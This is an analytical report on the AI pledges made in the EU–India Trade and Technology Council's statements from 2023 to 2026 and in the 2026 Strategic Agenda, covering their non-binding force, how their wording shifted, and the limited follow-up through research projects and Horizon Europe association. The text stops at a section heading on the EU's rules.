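# The EU–India Trade and Technology Council's pledges on trustworthy and human-centric AI

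## What is the EU–India Trade and Technology Council, and can its promises bind anyone?

The EU–India Trade and Technology Council (TTC) is a forum in which Indian ministers and members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, coordinate policy on trade, technology and security. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, announced it in April 2022, and the two sides set it up in February 2023. The council has met three times, in May 2023, February 2025 and July 2026, and each time issued a joint statement that included pledges on artificial intelligence (AI). The statements are political texts, and neither side can take the other to court over them.

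When the council launched, the EU already had one such forum, with the United States, and India had none, according to the European Commission's press release, *EU-India* (2023). The Commission attributed the new council to shared interests in trade and trusted technology, notably in the face of "rival governance models". Delivorias (2024) explained it more plainly in *EU-India Trade and Technology Council*, a briefing for the European Parliament, writing that experts see a joint effort to make the EU less dependent on China and India less dependent on Russia. AI is a small part of that effort.

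### AI before the TTC

AI was part of EU–India diplomacy before the TTC existed. At a summit in July 2020, the leaders endorsed the EU and India's five-year plan, *EU-India Strategic Partnership* (2020), which had one item under its AI heading. The two sides would share knowledge and expertise, including on "regulatory aspects including ethics", and promote a dialogue in research.

Ten months later the leaders met again, some in Porto and some by video link. In their *Joint Statement EU-India Leaders’ Meeting, 8 May 2021* (2021), they looked forward to "the early operationalisation of the Joint Task Force on Artificial Intelligence" and, in the same paragraph, agreed to "continue enhancing convergences between our regulatory frameworks".

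That second phrase, on regulatory convergence, seems to concern data protection rather than AI law. The sentence goes on to mention personal data, privacy and cross-border data flows, and nearly the same words appeared in the 2020 plan in an item only about data protection. Regulatory convergence means that two jurisdictions make their rules, or the way they apply them, more alike, which goes well beyond exchanging information or using the same technical standards. On AI, the furthest the leaders had gone was a line in the 2020 plan about "technical and regulatory cooperation" on a list of new technologies, which can happen without either side changing its rules.

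Searches turn up no record of the Task Force meeting. It may have met anyway, though the circumstances don't suggest it was active. At Porto the leaders also promised two working groups, on regulatory cooperation and on resilient supply chains. More than a year later neither existed, according to the European Commission's 2022 reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on EU-India future trade*. When the two sides wrote the rules for the TTC, they listed the Task Force among the things the new forum "could absorb".

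### Chairs, meetings and working groups

Those rules, the terms of reference, take up about three pages of the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement on the establishment of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2023). The Commission's executive vice-presidents for digital technology and for trade chair the TTC for the EU, and the ministers for external affairs, for commerce and industry, and for electronics and information technology chair it for India. In practice, the chairs have varied. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Brief on India-EU Bilateral Relations* records that at the third meeting a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, chaired in place of India's electronics minister, and the EU added a third chair, the commissioner for research.

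Ministers are supposed to meet at least once a year, alternately in the EU and in India, but they have not done so. At the start of 2024, Delivorias still listed the second meeting for "early 2024", but it took place on February 28, 2025, more than 21 months after the first. Both sides held general elections in the first half of 2024, which may explain some of the delay. The third meeting came another sixteen and a half months later. These gaps matter more than they would in other forums because ministers have to account for the last meeting at the next one, and the forum has no other means of holding anyone to a promise.

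Three working groups carry out the work between meetings. Working Group 1 handles AI, along with other strategic technologies, digital governance and digital connectivity. The second group covers green and clean energy technologies, and the third covers trade, investment and resilient value chains. The EU–US forum had ten groups, and observers had complained about its complexity, according to Agence Europe's *EU launches Trade and Technology Council (TTC) with New Delhi*.

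The group also handles 5G and 6G, quantum and high-performance computing, semiconductors, cloud systems, cyber security, digital skills, online platforms and start-ups. Under the terms of reference, its work in all these areas "could cover research, rules and regulation", along with joint training and capacity building. It may also discuss standards and certification for new technologies. AI regulation is therefore within its remit, but nothing in the terms obliges the group to take it up.

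Senior civil servants run the group. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department, and S. Krishnan, the top official of India's electronics and IT ministry, chaired its meeting in Brussels on October 31, 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU-India discuss progress in shared digital priorities* (2025). AI was on the agenda with half a dozen other subjects. The terms of reference also promise "structured and proactive" outreach to business and civil society at all levels, but there is reason to doubt that much of it happened. *Full-stack ahead* (2025), from the European think tank ECDPM, described the TTC as "dominated by official exchanges" up to then. ECDPM had an interest in pointing out the gap, because it was promoting its own dialogue, held on the morning of October 31. Still, Krishnan gave the keynote speech there, and an official of the Commission's AI office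 sat on the panel.

### How the EU side makes a joint statement

The EU has an elaborate procedure for non-binding texts, and much of it stems from a dispute over a Swiss financial contribution. In 2013 the Commission negotiated a non-binding text in which Switzerland undertook to negotiate a contribution of 45 million francs for Croatia. Two commissioners signed it without first asking the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers sit. The Council sued, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its favour in *Council v Commission* (2016). The court held that a decision to sign an agreement with another country requires an assessment of the EU's interests, whether or not the agreement is binding, and that the Commission's job of representing the EU abroad does not entitle it to sign alone.

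In *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), lawyers for the Council of the European Union set out the practical rule. The Council must authorise the opening of talks with a named partner on named issues. When the talks end, it must decide again on the actual text, even if the Commission has followed the Council's instructions.

For a TTC statement, then, the Commission gives early notice, gets authority to negotiate, works out a text with India and brings it back for approval. The best record of this is for the 2025 statement, in the Council of the European Union's *Second EU-India Trade and Technology Council (New Delhi, 28 February 2025)* (2025):

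- **January 23.** The Commission tells the member states' ambassadors in Brussels that it intends to negotiate.
- **February 4.** The ambassadors agree. The Council itself confirms this two weeks later, on February 18, as an item for adoption without debate.
- **January 30 to February 13.** The Commission shows partial drafts to the Council's committees on trade, telecommunications and research.
- **February 12.** It circulates a full draft. The ambassadors look at it on February 14 and send the Commission back to improve it.
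- **February 20.** It circulates a second version, which leaves out substantial trade amendments that India introduced late. The ambassadors send it back again the next day.
- **February 25.** A third version arrives, three days before the meeting. The Council's secretariat proposes approval in writing, with leave to adjust the wording afterwards as long as the substance stays the same.

A full draft existed six days before the Council formally approved the opening of negotiations. The problems recorded late in the process were about trade, and nothing in the note suggests a dispute over AI.

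The other two statements took about as long. The Commission circulated its 2023 notice on April 5, and the ambassadors approved the text on May 15, the day before the ministers met, according to Agence Europe's *EU is strengthening strategic ties with New Delhi through TTC*. The 2026 notice, the Council of the European Union's *Commission’s intention to start discussions with India on a Joint Statement* (2026), is dated June 7, for a meeting on July 15. Both times, the two sides had five to six weeks between the notice and the meeting to agree on a text that ranges from semiconductors to supply chains. That is probably enough time to settle on language both already use, but it is not much time to work out anything new on a subject as contested as AI regulation.

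### What force the promises have

The TTC's promises have no legal force. The Council of the European Union's April 2023 notice, *Intention to negotiate a non-binding instrument (NBI)* (2023), identifies the coming statement as non-binding in its title. A non-binding instrument is the EU's term for an international text that states political intentions and creates no legal duties. Of the three aims the Commission listed for the statement, only one, to "establish work plans and provide guidance" to the working groups, gives anyone work to do. The other two are to reaffirm the two sides' political commitment to the TTC and to underline the importance of the partnership.

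Because the statements are not treaties, India or the EU breaks no obligation if it ignores a pledge on AI, and the other side has no claim against it. The EU's treaty procedure, which gives the European Parliament a formal role, does not apply to the statements either; the Council and the Commission agreed on this point in the Swiss case. The terms of reference contain no procedure for disputes and no budget, so anything that costs money needs funds from elsewhere, such as a research programme or a ministry's own budget.

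The EU–India trade talks ran separately from the TTC by design. In 2022, the European Commission told Parliament that it intended to propose a chapter on dispute settlement in those talks, which would give the two sides a way to enforce their trade commitments. For technology policy, including AI, the EU and India chose a text without such an enforcement mechanism.

The only legal constraint here is internal to the EU. Under the Swiss judgment, the Commission would be acting illegally if it agreed a statement with India without the approval of the Council of the EU, and the Court could annul its decision. This would not give India a right to anything in the statement.

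The texts still have some value. Under the terms of reference, the working groups set up whatever technical work will best deliver the objectives that ministers agree. A line in a joint statement therefore works as an instruction to officials, who can cite it when they ask for staff time or a meeting. It also brings together people who would otherwise have little reason to know each other.

A non-binding text can also lead to a binding one, as the Swiss affair shows. Switzerland had explained years earlier that it could not conclude a binding agreement with the EU on such payments. The two sides wrote a memorandum instead, and Switzerland was then to sign an agreement with each country that would receive money. It signed one with Croatia in June 2015, less than two years after the text that caused the lawsuit. But the earlier text on Croatia specified a sum and a five-year period, and the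 Swiss government undertook in it to ask parliament for the funds, so anyone could tell whether Switzerland had kept its word. Officials would find it much harder to turn a vaguer promise into a binding agreement.

At the July 2026 TTC meeting, the two sides agreed to start formal negotiations on India's association to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and to aim to conclude them before the end of the year (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). An association agreement would be binding. The ministers also committed to finishing an upgrade of the TTC by then.

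### The phrases and bodies in the AI pledges

The pledges repeatedly use the adjectives "trustworthy" and "human-centric". "Trustworthy" AI became a fixed term in 2019, when an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. A month later the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI. India is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, which endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's that June. In EU–India texts, "trustworthy" roughly means that AI is lawful, safe, reliable and respectful of rights, but the two sides have no shared legal definition.

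"Human-centric" AI is AI that serves people's welfare and stays under human direction. The term expresses an attitude that engineers could not test a system for. Delivorias connects the TTC with the "human-centric vision of the digital economy and society" in the EU's 2021 strategy, the 2030 Digital Compass. The Commission was already using the term for AI in 2019, and EU and Indian leaders discussed "human-centric digitalisation" at their July 2020 summit, according to a statement republished by the High Commission of India in Pretoria.

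The pledges also name organisations, including the Global Partnership on AI (the Global Partnership), an intergovernmental initiative to connect AI research with practice. It started in 2020, with the EU and India among its founding members. India became its incoming chair in November 2022, six months before the TTC first met, and was its lead chair in 2024.

The European AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, under the EU AI Act. The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024, is a government programme for computing power, data, models, skills and safe AI. Under it the government set up the India AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, to carry out AI safety research and testing. The AI Office belongs to Viola's department and the IndiaAI Mission to Krishnan's ministry, so the two officials who chaired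 Working Group 1 in 2025 could also tell these bodies to work together.

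## What did the two sides pledge on AI, and how has the wording changed?

The EU and India have made their AI pledges in four texts. Three are the joint statements from the TTC's meetings, and the fourth is the Strategic Agenda, an action plan to 2030 that the two sides' leaders adopted at a summit in New Delhi on January 27, 2026. Most of the pledges concern research, the exchange of information and contact between the two sides' AI bodies. Neither side promised in any of the texts to bring its AI rules closer to the other's.

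### May 2023: one sentence

The first joint statement had one sentence on AI. In it, India and the EU said they would coordinate within the Global Partnership on AI and "explore bilateral cooperation" on trustworthy and responsible AI, including in research, according to ANI's *India, EU to coordinate within Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a news agency report that reproduces much of the statement.

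The promise to "explore" cooperation on AI committed the two sides to very little, since they could keep it by talking and then deciding to do nothing. The ministers set no output or date for it. They were more definite about semiconductors, where they agreed to coordinate their policies and aimed to conclude a memorandum of understanding by September 2023. They concluded it that November, two months late.

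The pledge became firmer when the Commission retold it. Daily Excelsior's *India, EU committed to deepening partnership to accelerate growth and deployment* quotes the EU's account of the meeting, in which the partners "committed to seek cooperation" on trustworthy AI. In the European Commission's Polish text, *Pogłębianie strategicznego zaangażowania w handlu i technologii głównym celem pierwszego posiedzenia* (2023), they committed to cooperation outright. The press releases therefore overstate what the ministers promised.

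### February 2025: the AI bodies come in

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, published the *Joint statement on the second meeting of the EU-India Trade and Technology* (2025). In it, the two sides "reiterated" their commitment to AI that is safe, secure, trustworthy, human-centric, sustainable and responsible, and to promoting this vision internationally. At the first meeting, they had applied only two of those six adjectives to AI.

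The European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission also agreed to deepen their cooperation. This was the first time a TTC statement made particular organisations responsible for an AI pledge, so it is possible to ask them later what they did. The pledge is narrow, committing the two bodies to exchange information on "common open research questions for developing trustworthy AI". The statement does not cover sharing what the AI Office learns from applying the EU AI Act.

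The two sides also pledged to "enhance cooperation on large language models", without specifying how. They pledged to use AI for human development and the common good as well, and their joint projects might produce "tools and frameworks for ethical and responsible AI". This is the closest the 2025 statement comes to naming a product, though only as an example. All this was to build on joint supercomputing research into natural hazards, climate change and bioinformatics. That research is a sensible base for AI that predicts floods, but its relevance to ethical frameworks is less obvious.

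None of the AI pledges came with funding. In the same statement, the two sides agreed on joint calls for research on battery recycling, marine plastic litter and hydrogen from waste, with an estimated budget of about €60 million.

### January 2026: what the EU proposed and what India accepted

Four months before the summit, the EU set out what it wanted from the Strategic Agenda in the *Joint Communication on a New Strategic EU-India Agenda* (2025), written by the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief. Most of its paragraph on AI reappears in the text the leaders adopted, which the Council of the European Union published in *EU-India Summit (New Delhi, 27 January 2026)* (2026).

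Item 2.1.6 of the Agenda lists the same areas for cooperation as the proposal, in the same order: large language models, multilingual language datasets, AI training datasets, and AI for public goods such as healthcare, agriculture and climate action. Item 2.1.7 is about developing "trustworthy, sustainable, human-centric AI". The Commission had also proposed "advanced", the only adjective left out of the Agenda. Item 2.1.1 lists AI among several technologies for collaborative research.

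Item 2.1.7 also has the strongest safety language of the four texts. It extends the link between the AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission to the India AI Safety Institute, and its purpose is "to expand AI safety, testing, and evaluation". Testing is more concrete than a shared vision because one can check whether the institutions test models together or share methods and results.

The EU's language on regulation fared worse:

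- **Digital rules.** The Commission had proposed that the two sides work more closely on rules for cybersecurity, digital markets, online platforms and the handling of data, on the basis of "reciprocity, international standards, and human rights". Item 2.2.1 keeps the phrase "strengthened regulatory collaboration" but has neither the list of subjects nor the guiding principles.
- **Data protection.** The Commission wanted to promote a robust data protection framework and "convergence in its implementation". In the Agenda, the two sides would only "strengthen engagements" on such frameworks.
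- **New technologies in general.** The Commission had proposed cooperating on every stage from research to market, with standards and regulation among them. In their summit statement, the leaders described collaboration "across the entire value chain" as linking research to business and the market, and regulation is absent from that sentence.
- **Global AI governance.** The Commission wrote of coordinating in order to "defend" a responsible, human-centric approach to AI. In item 4.3.9, the two sides would coordinate at the UN and elsewhere "towards" such an approach, "among others", which seems to leave room for different ones.

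India may have struck out the regulatory wording, but the published texts don't show who asked for which change, and the EU's member states had their own views. The Commission had also never listed AI among the subjects for regulatory collaboration. India accepted almost all of the EU's proposals on AI, which included very little about rules.

According to a footnote, the 2026 Agenda "creates no financial commitments" and no binding rights or obligations. The footnote also states that the Agenda replaces the leaders' 2020 plan, under which the two sides were to share expertise on the regulatory aspects of AI, although the EU had no AI law at the time. None of the new plan's AI items mentions regulation.

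### July 2026: adoption and a possible roadmap

The third TTC statement is available as a repost of a release by India's foreign ministry. Its AI passage has a different subject from the earlier ones. The two sides agreed to continue exchanging best practices on AI adoption, as Digital Policy Alert's *EU-India adopted a joint statement following Trade and Technology Council third meeting* (2026) also records, with healthcare as a possible focus. They also agreed to "explore" a Joint AI Roadmap, but they would have to decide to write one and agree on its contents before any new activity could begin.

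The table lists the main AI pledges in the four texts.

| Text | Subject | Verb | Body named | Deliverable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Work in the Global Partnership | coordinate | Global Partnership | None | None |
| May 2023 | Trustworthy and responsible AI, including research | explore | None | None | None |
| February 2025 | Shared vision of safe, trustworthy, human-centric AI | promote | None | None | None |
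| February 2025 | Links between AI bodies, information on research questions | deepen | European AI Office, IndiaAI Mission | None | None |
| February 2025 | Large language models | enhance | None | None | None |
| February 2025 | AI for human development and the common good | harness | None | Tools and frameworks for ethical AI, as an example | None |
| January 2026, item 2.1.1 | Joint research on AI and other technologies | promote | None | None | None |
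| January 2026, item 2.1.6 | Language models, datasets, AI for public goods | cooperate | None | None | None |
| January 2026, item 2.1.7 | Trustworthy AI, including safety, testing and evaluation | develop | European AI Office, IndiaAI Mission, India AI Safety Institute | None | None |
| January 2026, item 2.2.1 | Digital ecosystem, including regulatory collaboration | deepen | None | None | None |
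| January 2026, item 4.3.9 | AI governance in international forums | coordinate | United Nations | A successful AI Impact Summit | February 2026 |
| July 2026 | Best practices for AI adoption, possibly in healthcare | continue exchanging | None | None | None |
| July 2026 | Joint AI Roadmap | explore | None | A roadmap, if the two sides decide to write one | None |

Only one of the thirteen pledges has a date, which is the date of a summit India was already organising. The ministers began with "explore" in 2023 and returned to it in 2026, so the verbs did not get steadily stronger.

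### What dropped out, and why

The Global Partnership appears only in the 2023 statement. In 2025 the two sides promised to promote their vision of AI internationally but did not name a forum, and in January 2026 they chose the UN and other multilateral settings. None of the later texts explains the change, which is a little surprising because India was the Global Partnership's lead chair as recently as 2024.

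The July 2026 statement omits more. Its AI paragraph does not use the words "trustworthy" or "human-centric", or mention the European AI Office or the India AI Safety Institute. These omissions are unlikely to be an oversight, because officials had several chances to notice them. The Austrian parliament's file on the Council of the European Union's *Third Meeting of the India-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2026) lists four documents carrying the draft statement between June 19 and July 9.

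The wording may have changed because the two governments have become more interested in getting AI into use than in making it trustworthy. The new subject matter and the tone of the meeting are both consistent with this. According to the European Commission's *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council*, the two sides agreed to focus on strategic value chains and on "deepening business engagement".

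Another possible explanation is that the ministers saw no need to repeat the Strategic Agenda. Their leaders had agreed on the adjectives and the institutions less than six months earlier, in a plan that runs to 2030, and item 2.1.7 still applies whether or not the TTC mentions it. Under the Agenda, the TTC reviews progress on technology, while a separate Strategic Dialogue between ministers reviews global issues, including coordination on AI at the UN. One would therefore expect a TTC statement to leave out a line about promoting human-centric AI around the world.

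The division of labour explains the missing adjectives fairly well. It explains the missing institutions less well, because the AI Office's work with the India AI Safety Institute belongs to the part of the Agenda that the TTC is supposed to review. The July meeting was the ministers' first since the leaders adopted the Agenda, so it was the natural time to report on that work or set a next step. Both explanations are probably partly right, though neither side has given a reason. The Joint AI Roadmap, if it ever appears, would be better evidence, because a wish to avoid repetition would be an unlikely reason to leave safety testing out of it.

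### Did they ever promise convergence on trustworthy AI?

The two sides did not pledge convergence on AI. The whole AI pledge in the 2023 statement is one sentence about the Global Partnership on AI and exploring cooperation. Both ANI and Daily Excelsior carry that sentence, which does not mention convergence. The word appears once in the 2025 statement, in an opening passage about geopolitics where the two sides welcome their "growing strategic convergence". The Strategic Agenda does not contain the word.

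The two sides agreed on a set of principles, most fully in 2025. Such an agreement is much weaker than an alignment of laws. Two governments can both pursue safe and trustworthy AI while one writes detailed legal duties for companies and the other relies on voluntary guidance, without either breaking its pledge. To promise convergence, they would have to commit to changing particular rules or practices.

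The same ministers used language of that kind for other technologies, so they could have used it for AI if they had wanted to. In 2025 they stressed the need for mutual recognition of electronic signatures, so that a signature valid on one side would count on the other. They agreed to work towards interoperable digital public infrastructure, such as digital identity systems, and to explore cooperation on harmonising standards for electric-vehicle charging. In the Strategic Agenda, the leaders added common benchmarking standards for supercomputing.

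Some of the confusion probably comes from how others describe the texts. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation worldwide, files the July 2026 statement under "artificial intelligence regulation" and classes it as a design requirement, although an exchange of best practices on adoption places no requirements on AI designers. Another likely source is the leaders' 2021 phrase about "enhancing convergences" between regulatory frameworks, which seems to have concerned data protection. The Commission tried to reintroduce convergence on data protection in September 2025, but the leaders adopted an Agenda without it.

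Item 2.1.7 comes closest to convergence in practice. If the European AI Office and the India AI Safety Institute tested models by the same methods, developers might face similar checks in both places without either side changing its law. But the item does not mention common methods, so the two institutions could expand their testing separately and still satisfy it.

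## What has been done about the pledges?

The EU and India have worked together more on research that uses AI than on AI itself. They run a joint supercomputing project worth about €5 million, they fund marine pollution research that includes AI models, and in November 2026 they finished negotiating India's entry into the EU's research programme. They have signed no agreement on AI, and there is no public record of the joint safety and testing work that their leaders promised in January 2026.

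### Contact between the AI bodies

There is no known meeting, agreement or joint test between the European AI Office and either the IndiaAI Mission or the India AI Safety Institute, although the EU and India promised closer links between these bodies.

Officials may have kept the 2025 pledge, which was to exchange information on research questions, since they could do that by email. But both institutions would want credit for a joint test, and ministers would have had good reason to mention one when they met in July 2026. They don't seem to have done so. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioners Šefčovič and Zaharieva* gives the EU's account of that meeting. In it, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, listed AI first among areas for practical cooperation, but her only example was a summit that India had hosted. India's foreign minister, Jaishankar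 (2026), did not mention AI in *Press remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar*.

The officials above these bodies met at the Working Group 1 meeting on October 31, 2025. They reviewed progress and discussed what to do before the next ministerial meeting, but the European Commission reported no decisions. The closest thing to documented contact between the AI Office and India's electronics and IT ministry is ECDPM's event that morning, where both had speakers.

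The only AI pledge with a date concerned the summit Virkkunen mentioned, the AI Impact Summit, which was held in New Delhi in February 2026. The EU and India held joint panels there, and the participating countries issued a declaration on sharing AI's benefits, so the two sides can fairly say they kept that pledge.

### The Global Partnership

The 2023 pledge to coordinate within the Global Partnership on AI looked promising because India was about to lead the organisation and the EU was finishing its AI law. Ankita Dutta wrote at ORF, an Indian think tank, that people expected the coordination to advance cooperation on AI regulation as well as innovation.

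India hosted the Global Partnership's ministers in New Delhi on December 13, 2023. In their *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they committed to advancing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in their own jurisdictions, through regulation where appropriate. They made sustainable agriculture a new priority. They also backed India's plan, as lead chair for 2024, to widen access to computing power, datasets and other resources for AI research.

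The declaration uses all six adjectives that the EU and India applied to AI at the TTC in February 2025, except that it has "human-centred" instead of "human-centric". The shared vision of 2025 was not much of an advance, because both sides and the other members of the Global Partnership had accepted nearly the same words fourteen months earlier.

None of this shows the EU and India acting together. The ministers thanked India and Japan for their leadership but did not single out the EU. Delivorias wrote in January 2024 that the enhanced coordination "is happening", but he gave no example of a joint proposal or project, and none has turned up since.

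In the New Delhi declaration, the ministers had promised to strengthen the Global Partnership's "independent and unique identity". In July 2024, at another meeting in New Delhi, the members merged it with the OECD's work on AI. The combined partnership kept the name, and India takes part on an equal footing with OECD members. The merger may be one reason the TTC's later statements don't mention the Global Partnership, since the separate organisation ministers had in mind in 2023 no longer exists.

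### The supercomputing project

The ministers wanted to build their AI cooperation on joint research into natural hazards, climate change and bioinformatics. That research is a supercomputing project called GANANA. According to EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, it has a budget of €4,999,523 and runs from February 1, 2025 to the end of 2028. KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, coordinates it. The Indian partners include the national weather service, an institute for earthquake research and C-DAC, the government's centre for advanced computing.

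The TTC's AI pledges contributed little to GANANA, which grew out of a pact on high-performance and quantum computing that the EU and India made in November 2022, before the TTC existed. Progress stalled until the EU activated its part of the pact in February 2024, according to Digital Watch's *India and the EU collaborate on High-Performance Computing*, and India followed with a call for proposals. The project had been running for almost four weeks when the ministers announced that AI cooperation would build on this research.

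AI is also a small part of GANANA's work. *Strengthening EU-India collaboration in high-performance computing*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, lists its objectives as exchanging expertise, sharing computing resources, improving scientific software and finding long-term funding for the partnership. They do not include AI. Bergh (2025), in *GANANA*, described one task that involves AI, in which KTH will help develop a framework for the "AI-driven" prediction of immunogenic peptides, protein fragments that provoke an immune response. Such predictions could help researchers design vaccines, but they have little to do with the ethical frameworks that the ministers hoped for.

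It is too early to judge GANANA's science. All the European partners and three of the Indian ones met in Stockholm in May 2025 to plan the work, and the partners had spent much of that spring setting up ways to collaborate. *Discover GANANA* (2026), from the Italian partner CMCC, advertised a webinar for July 3, 2026, on the first year's achievements and challenges. On July 15, according to the European Commission, the TTC's ministers agreed to "reflect on further collaboration" in supercomputing, including through a coordinated project on the same three subjects. They may have meant a successor to GANANA or been re-announcing GANANA itself.

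### Horizon Europe

India's association to Horizon Europe, which has a budget of €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, is the most substantial result of the July 2026 meeting so far, and the negotiators worked fast. Exploratory talks began on February 6, 2026, ten days after the leaders' summit. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2026) is dated June 12, and formal negotiations opened on July 17, two days after the TTC meeting. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, hoped to finish by early October. The Commission announced the conclusion of negotiations on November 6, about a month later but well before the official year-end deadline.

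*India clears path to join EU’s €93b Horizon Europe research programme* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that both sides still have to complete their internal procedures and sign the agreement on India's association to Horizon Europe, which they plan for January 2027 onwards. Indian organisations could then receive EU money directly and lead projects, and India would pay into the programme. This applies only to Pillar II, the part of Horizon Europe for collaborative research on subjects such as health, climate and digital technologies.

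Association would remove a practical obstacle for AI researchers. In recent joint calls, Indian ministries had to provide part of the money, so each call needed its own arrangement with the ministry responsible for its subject. With association, an Indian university could join or lead a European consortium on, say, language models for healthcare, if Pillar II has a suitable call. The Indian government expects "co-development of critical technologies, standards and solutions at scale", according to IANS's *India, EU negotiations to join ‘Horizon Europe’ programme completed* (2026).

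The deal has two limitations. Neither side has announced any funds within it for AI, let alone for trustworthy AI, so Indian AI researchers will have to compete for grants like everyone else. Horizon Europe also ends in 2027, which leaves India one year in it if it joins on schedule. But the title of the Council's decision refers to Indian participation in "Union programmes" generally, so the agreement may make it easier for India to join the programme that follows.

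### AI for the public good

The best example so far of the promised AI for the common good is in ocean research. On May 16, 2025, the EU and India opened research calls on marine pollution and on making hydrogen from waste, worth €41 million in total, according to EEAS's *EU India join hands to find innovative research solutions to Marine Pollution* (2025). Horizon Europe and two Indian ministries share the cost.

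One of the marine projects, HARMONY, makes substantial use of AI. Pollutants in the sea occur in mixtures, and their combined effect on an animal can differ from what tests of each chemical alone would suggest. According to CORDIS, HARMONY's researchers plan to build AI models that predict how these mixtures accumulate in food webs and harm different species, and to check their methods at eight field sites in the EU and India. The project has a budget of €6 million, according to the University of Stavanger's *Funding for research on marine ecosystems and climate change*.

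A second project, SEATRACE, led by Spain's national research council, relies more on conventional tools. CORDIS lists its tools as passive sampling, tests on bacterial and human cells, optical sensors and drones. The Indian partners will also test ways to reduce plastic waste where it is worst.

Jaishankar said in July 2026 that the joint research on marine pollution, hydrogen and batteries was "now at a pilot-scale validation". This seems overstated for the marine projects, because the call had opened only fourteen months earlier and the researchers had to apply, win the grant and build their models before validating anything. He may have been describing what the projects are designed to do.

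Through HARMONY, the EU and India are paying for AI that serves a public purpose, but the project came out of the TTC's work on green technology, and its funders chose it as pollution research. The AI pledges have produced nothing comparable. There is no sign of a joint project on agriculture or on multilingual datasets. The lack of multilingual work is a pity, because India's constitution recognises 22 languages, the EU has 24 official ones, and both have an interest in models that work beyond English. On health, GANANA includes a peptide task, and the ministers agreed in July 2026 to explore best practices.

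### How AI compares with the group's other subjects

AI has been on the TTC's agenda since its first meeting, but the two sides have signed no document on it. Working Group 1 has produced signed documents on other subjects. The two sides finalised the semiconductor memorandum on November 23, 2023, and signed an administrative agreement on electronic signatures in January 2026, eleven months after the ministers raised the subject.

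| Subject | Signed instrument | Activity under way | Next step agreed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Memorandum, November 2023 | Exchanges under the memorandum | Work towards early warning of supply problems |
| Electronic signatures | Administrative agreement, January 2026 | Technical work on mutual recognition | Extend the work to digital wallets |
| Supercomputing | Pact of November 2022, before the TTC | GANANA | Reflect on further collaboration |
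| Skilled IT workers | None for the pilot office | EU office in India advising on legal migration, since February 2026 | Continue to support mobility |
| AI | None | Exchange of best practices | Explore a Joint AI Roadmap |

The semiconductor memorandum suggests that this is not due to the distance between the EU's AI law and India's lighter approach. IEU Monitoring (2023) reported that the EU and India intended to share experience and best practices, find areas for joint research, promote skills, and exchange information on public subsidies. They could have agreed to do most of the same things for AI without changing either side's rules.

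More likely, nobody asked for a document on AI. The ministers set a date for the semiconductor memorandum at their first meeting, and they had a well-defined technical problem to solve on electronic signatures. They gave officials neither a deadline nor a well-defined problem for AI.

A signature doesn't guarantee much either. More than two and a half years after the semiconductor memorandum, Virkkunen was still talking about working "towards" a practical framework for early warning on supply chains. But the memorandum does list agreed tasks against which outsiders can measure progress, and they have no such list for AI.

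### Criticism of the TTC and the officials' answers

In July 2026, Jaishankar said that the third meeting "breaks new ground by holding a business roundtable in parallel", which partly answers ECDPM's complaint about the dominance of official exchanges. The terms of reference also promised outreach to civil society, but neither he nor the commissioners mentioned any. For trustworthy AI, that outreach is more important than outreach to business, because much of the expertise on harms is outside companies and ministries.

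Zaharieva addressed the broader suspicion that the TTC is mostly talk. She said the two sides had agreed in Delhi half a year earlier to make the meetings "really practical", and insisted that they were now delivering results. As evidence, she cited the Horizon Europe talks, a partnership for start-ups, an innovation hub for electric-vehicle charging and testing, and €60 million for joint research.

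Her case was weaker than it sounded on the day, because the Horizon Europe negotiations had not formally opened, the ministers had only just agreed to set up the hub and the partnership, and the €60 million was already in the February 2025 statement. It is stronger now that the negotiators have finished the Horizon Europe deal within four months. But it is still not about AI, since none of her four examples is an AI project.

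On AI, results have fallen furthest short of expectations in regulatory cooperation, which Dutta had hoped for. Virkkunen would presumably answer such doubts with her claim that the EU and India "are moving from dialogue to practical cooperation", with follow-up actions on AI and other matters. But the AI follow-up the Commission described was to explore best practices, which is a form of dialogue.

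### The Joint AI Roadmap and the TTC upgrade

As of early December 2026, there is no news of the Joint AI Roadmap that the ministers agreed in July to explore, or of a decision to write one. The ministers set no deadline for it.

The deadline for upgrading the TTC is the end of 2026, and the two sides have not announced that they have finished. The Commission has not said what the upgrade would involve beyond "strengthening" the forum. Senior diplomats from both sides reviewed progress on the Strategic Agenda and discussed the TTC in New Delhi on November 9, according to The New Indian Express' *India, EU resolve to boost tech and investment ties* (2026). The article's opening list of technologies on which they promised closer ties included quantum, semiconductors and biotechnology, but not AI.

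Modi is due in Europe in December, and officials expect him to sign the EU–India free trade agreement on December 16, according to Times of Oman's *India-EU FTA likely to be signed on December 16* (2026). The signing would be a convenient time to announce the upgrade, two weeks before the deadline.

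## How do the pledges fit with the EU AI Act and India's lighter approach?

The TTC's pledges are compatible with both systems because neither side promised to change its AI rules. The EU has a binding law on AI, while India relies on voluntary guidelines and on laws about data, online content and particular industries. A company that sells AI in both places has to satisfy each set of rules separately, and the pledges have not reduced that work.

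### The EU's rules

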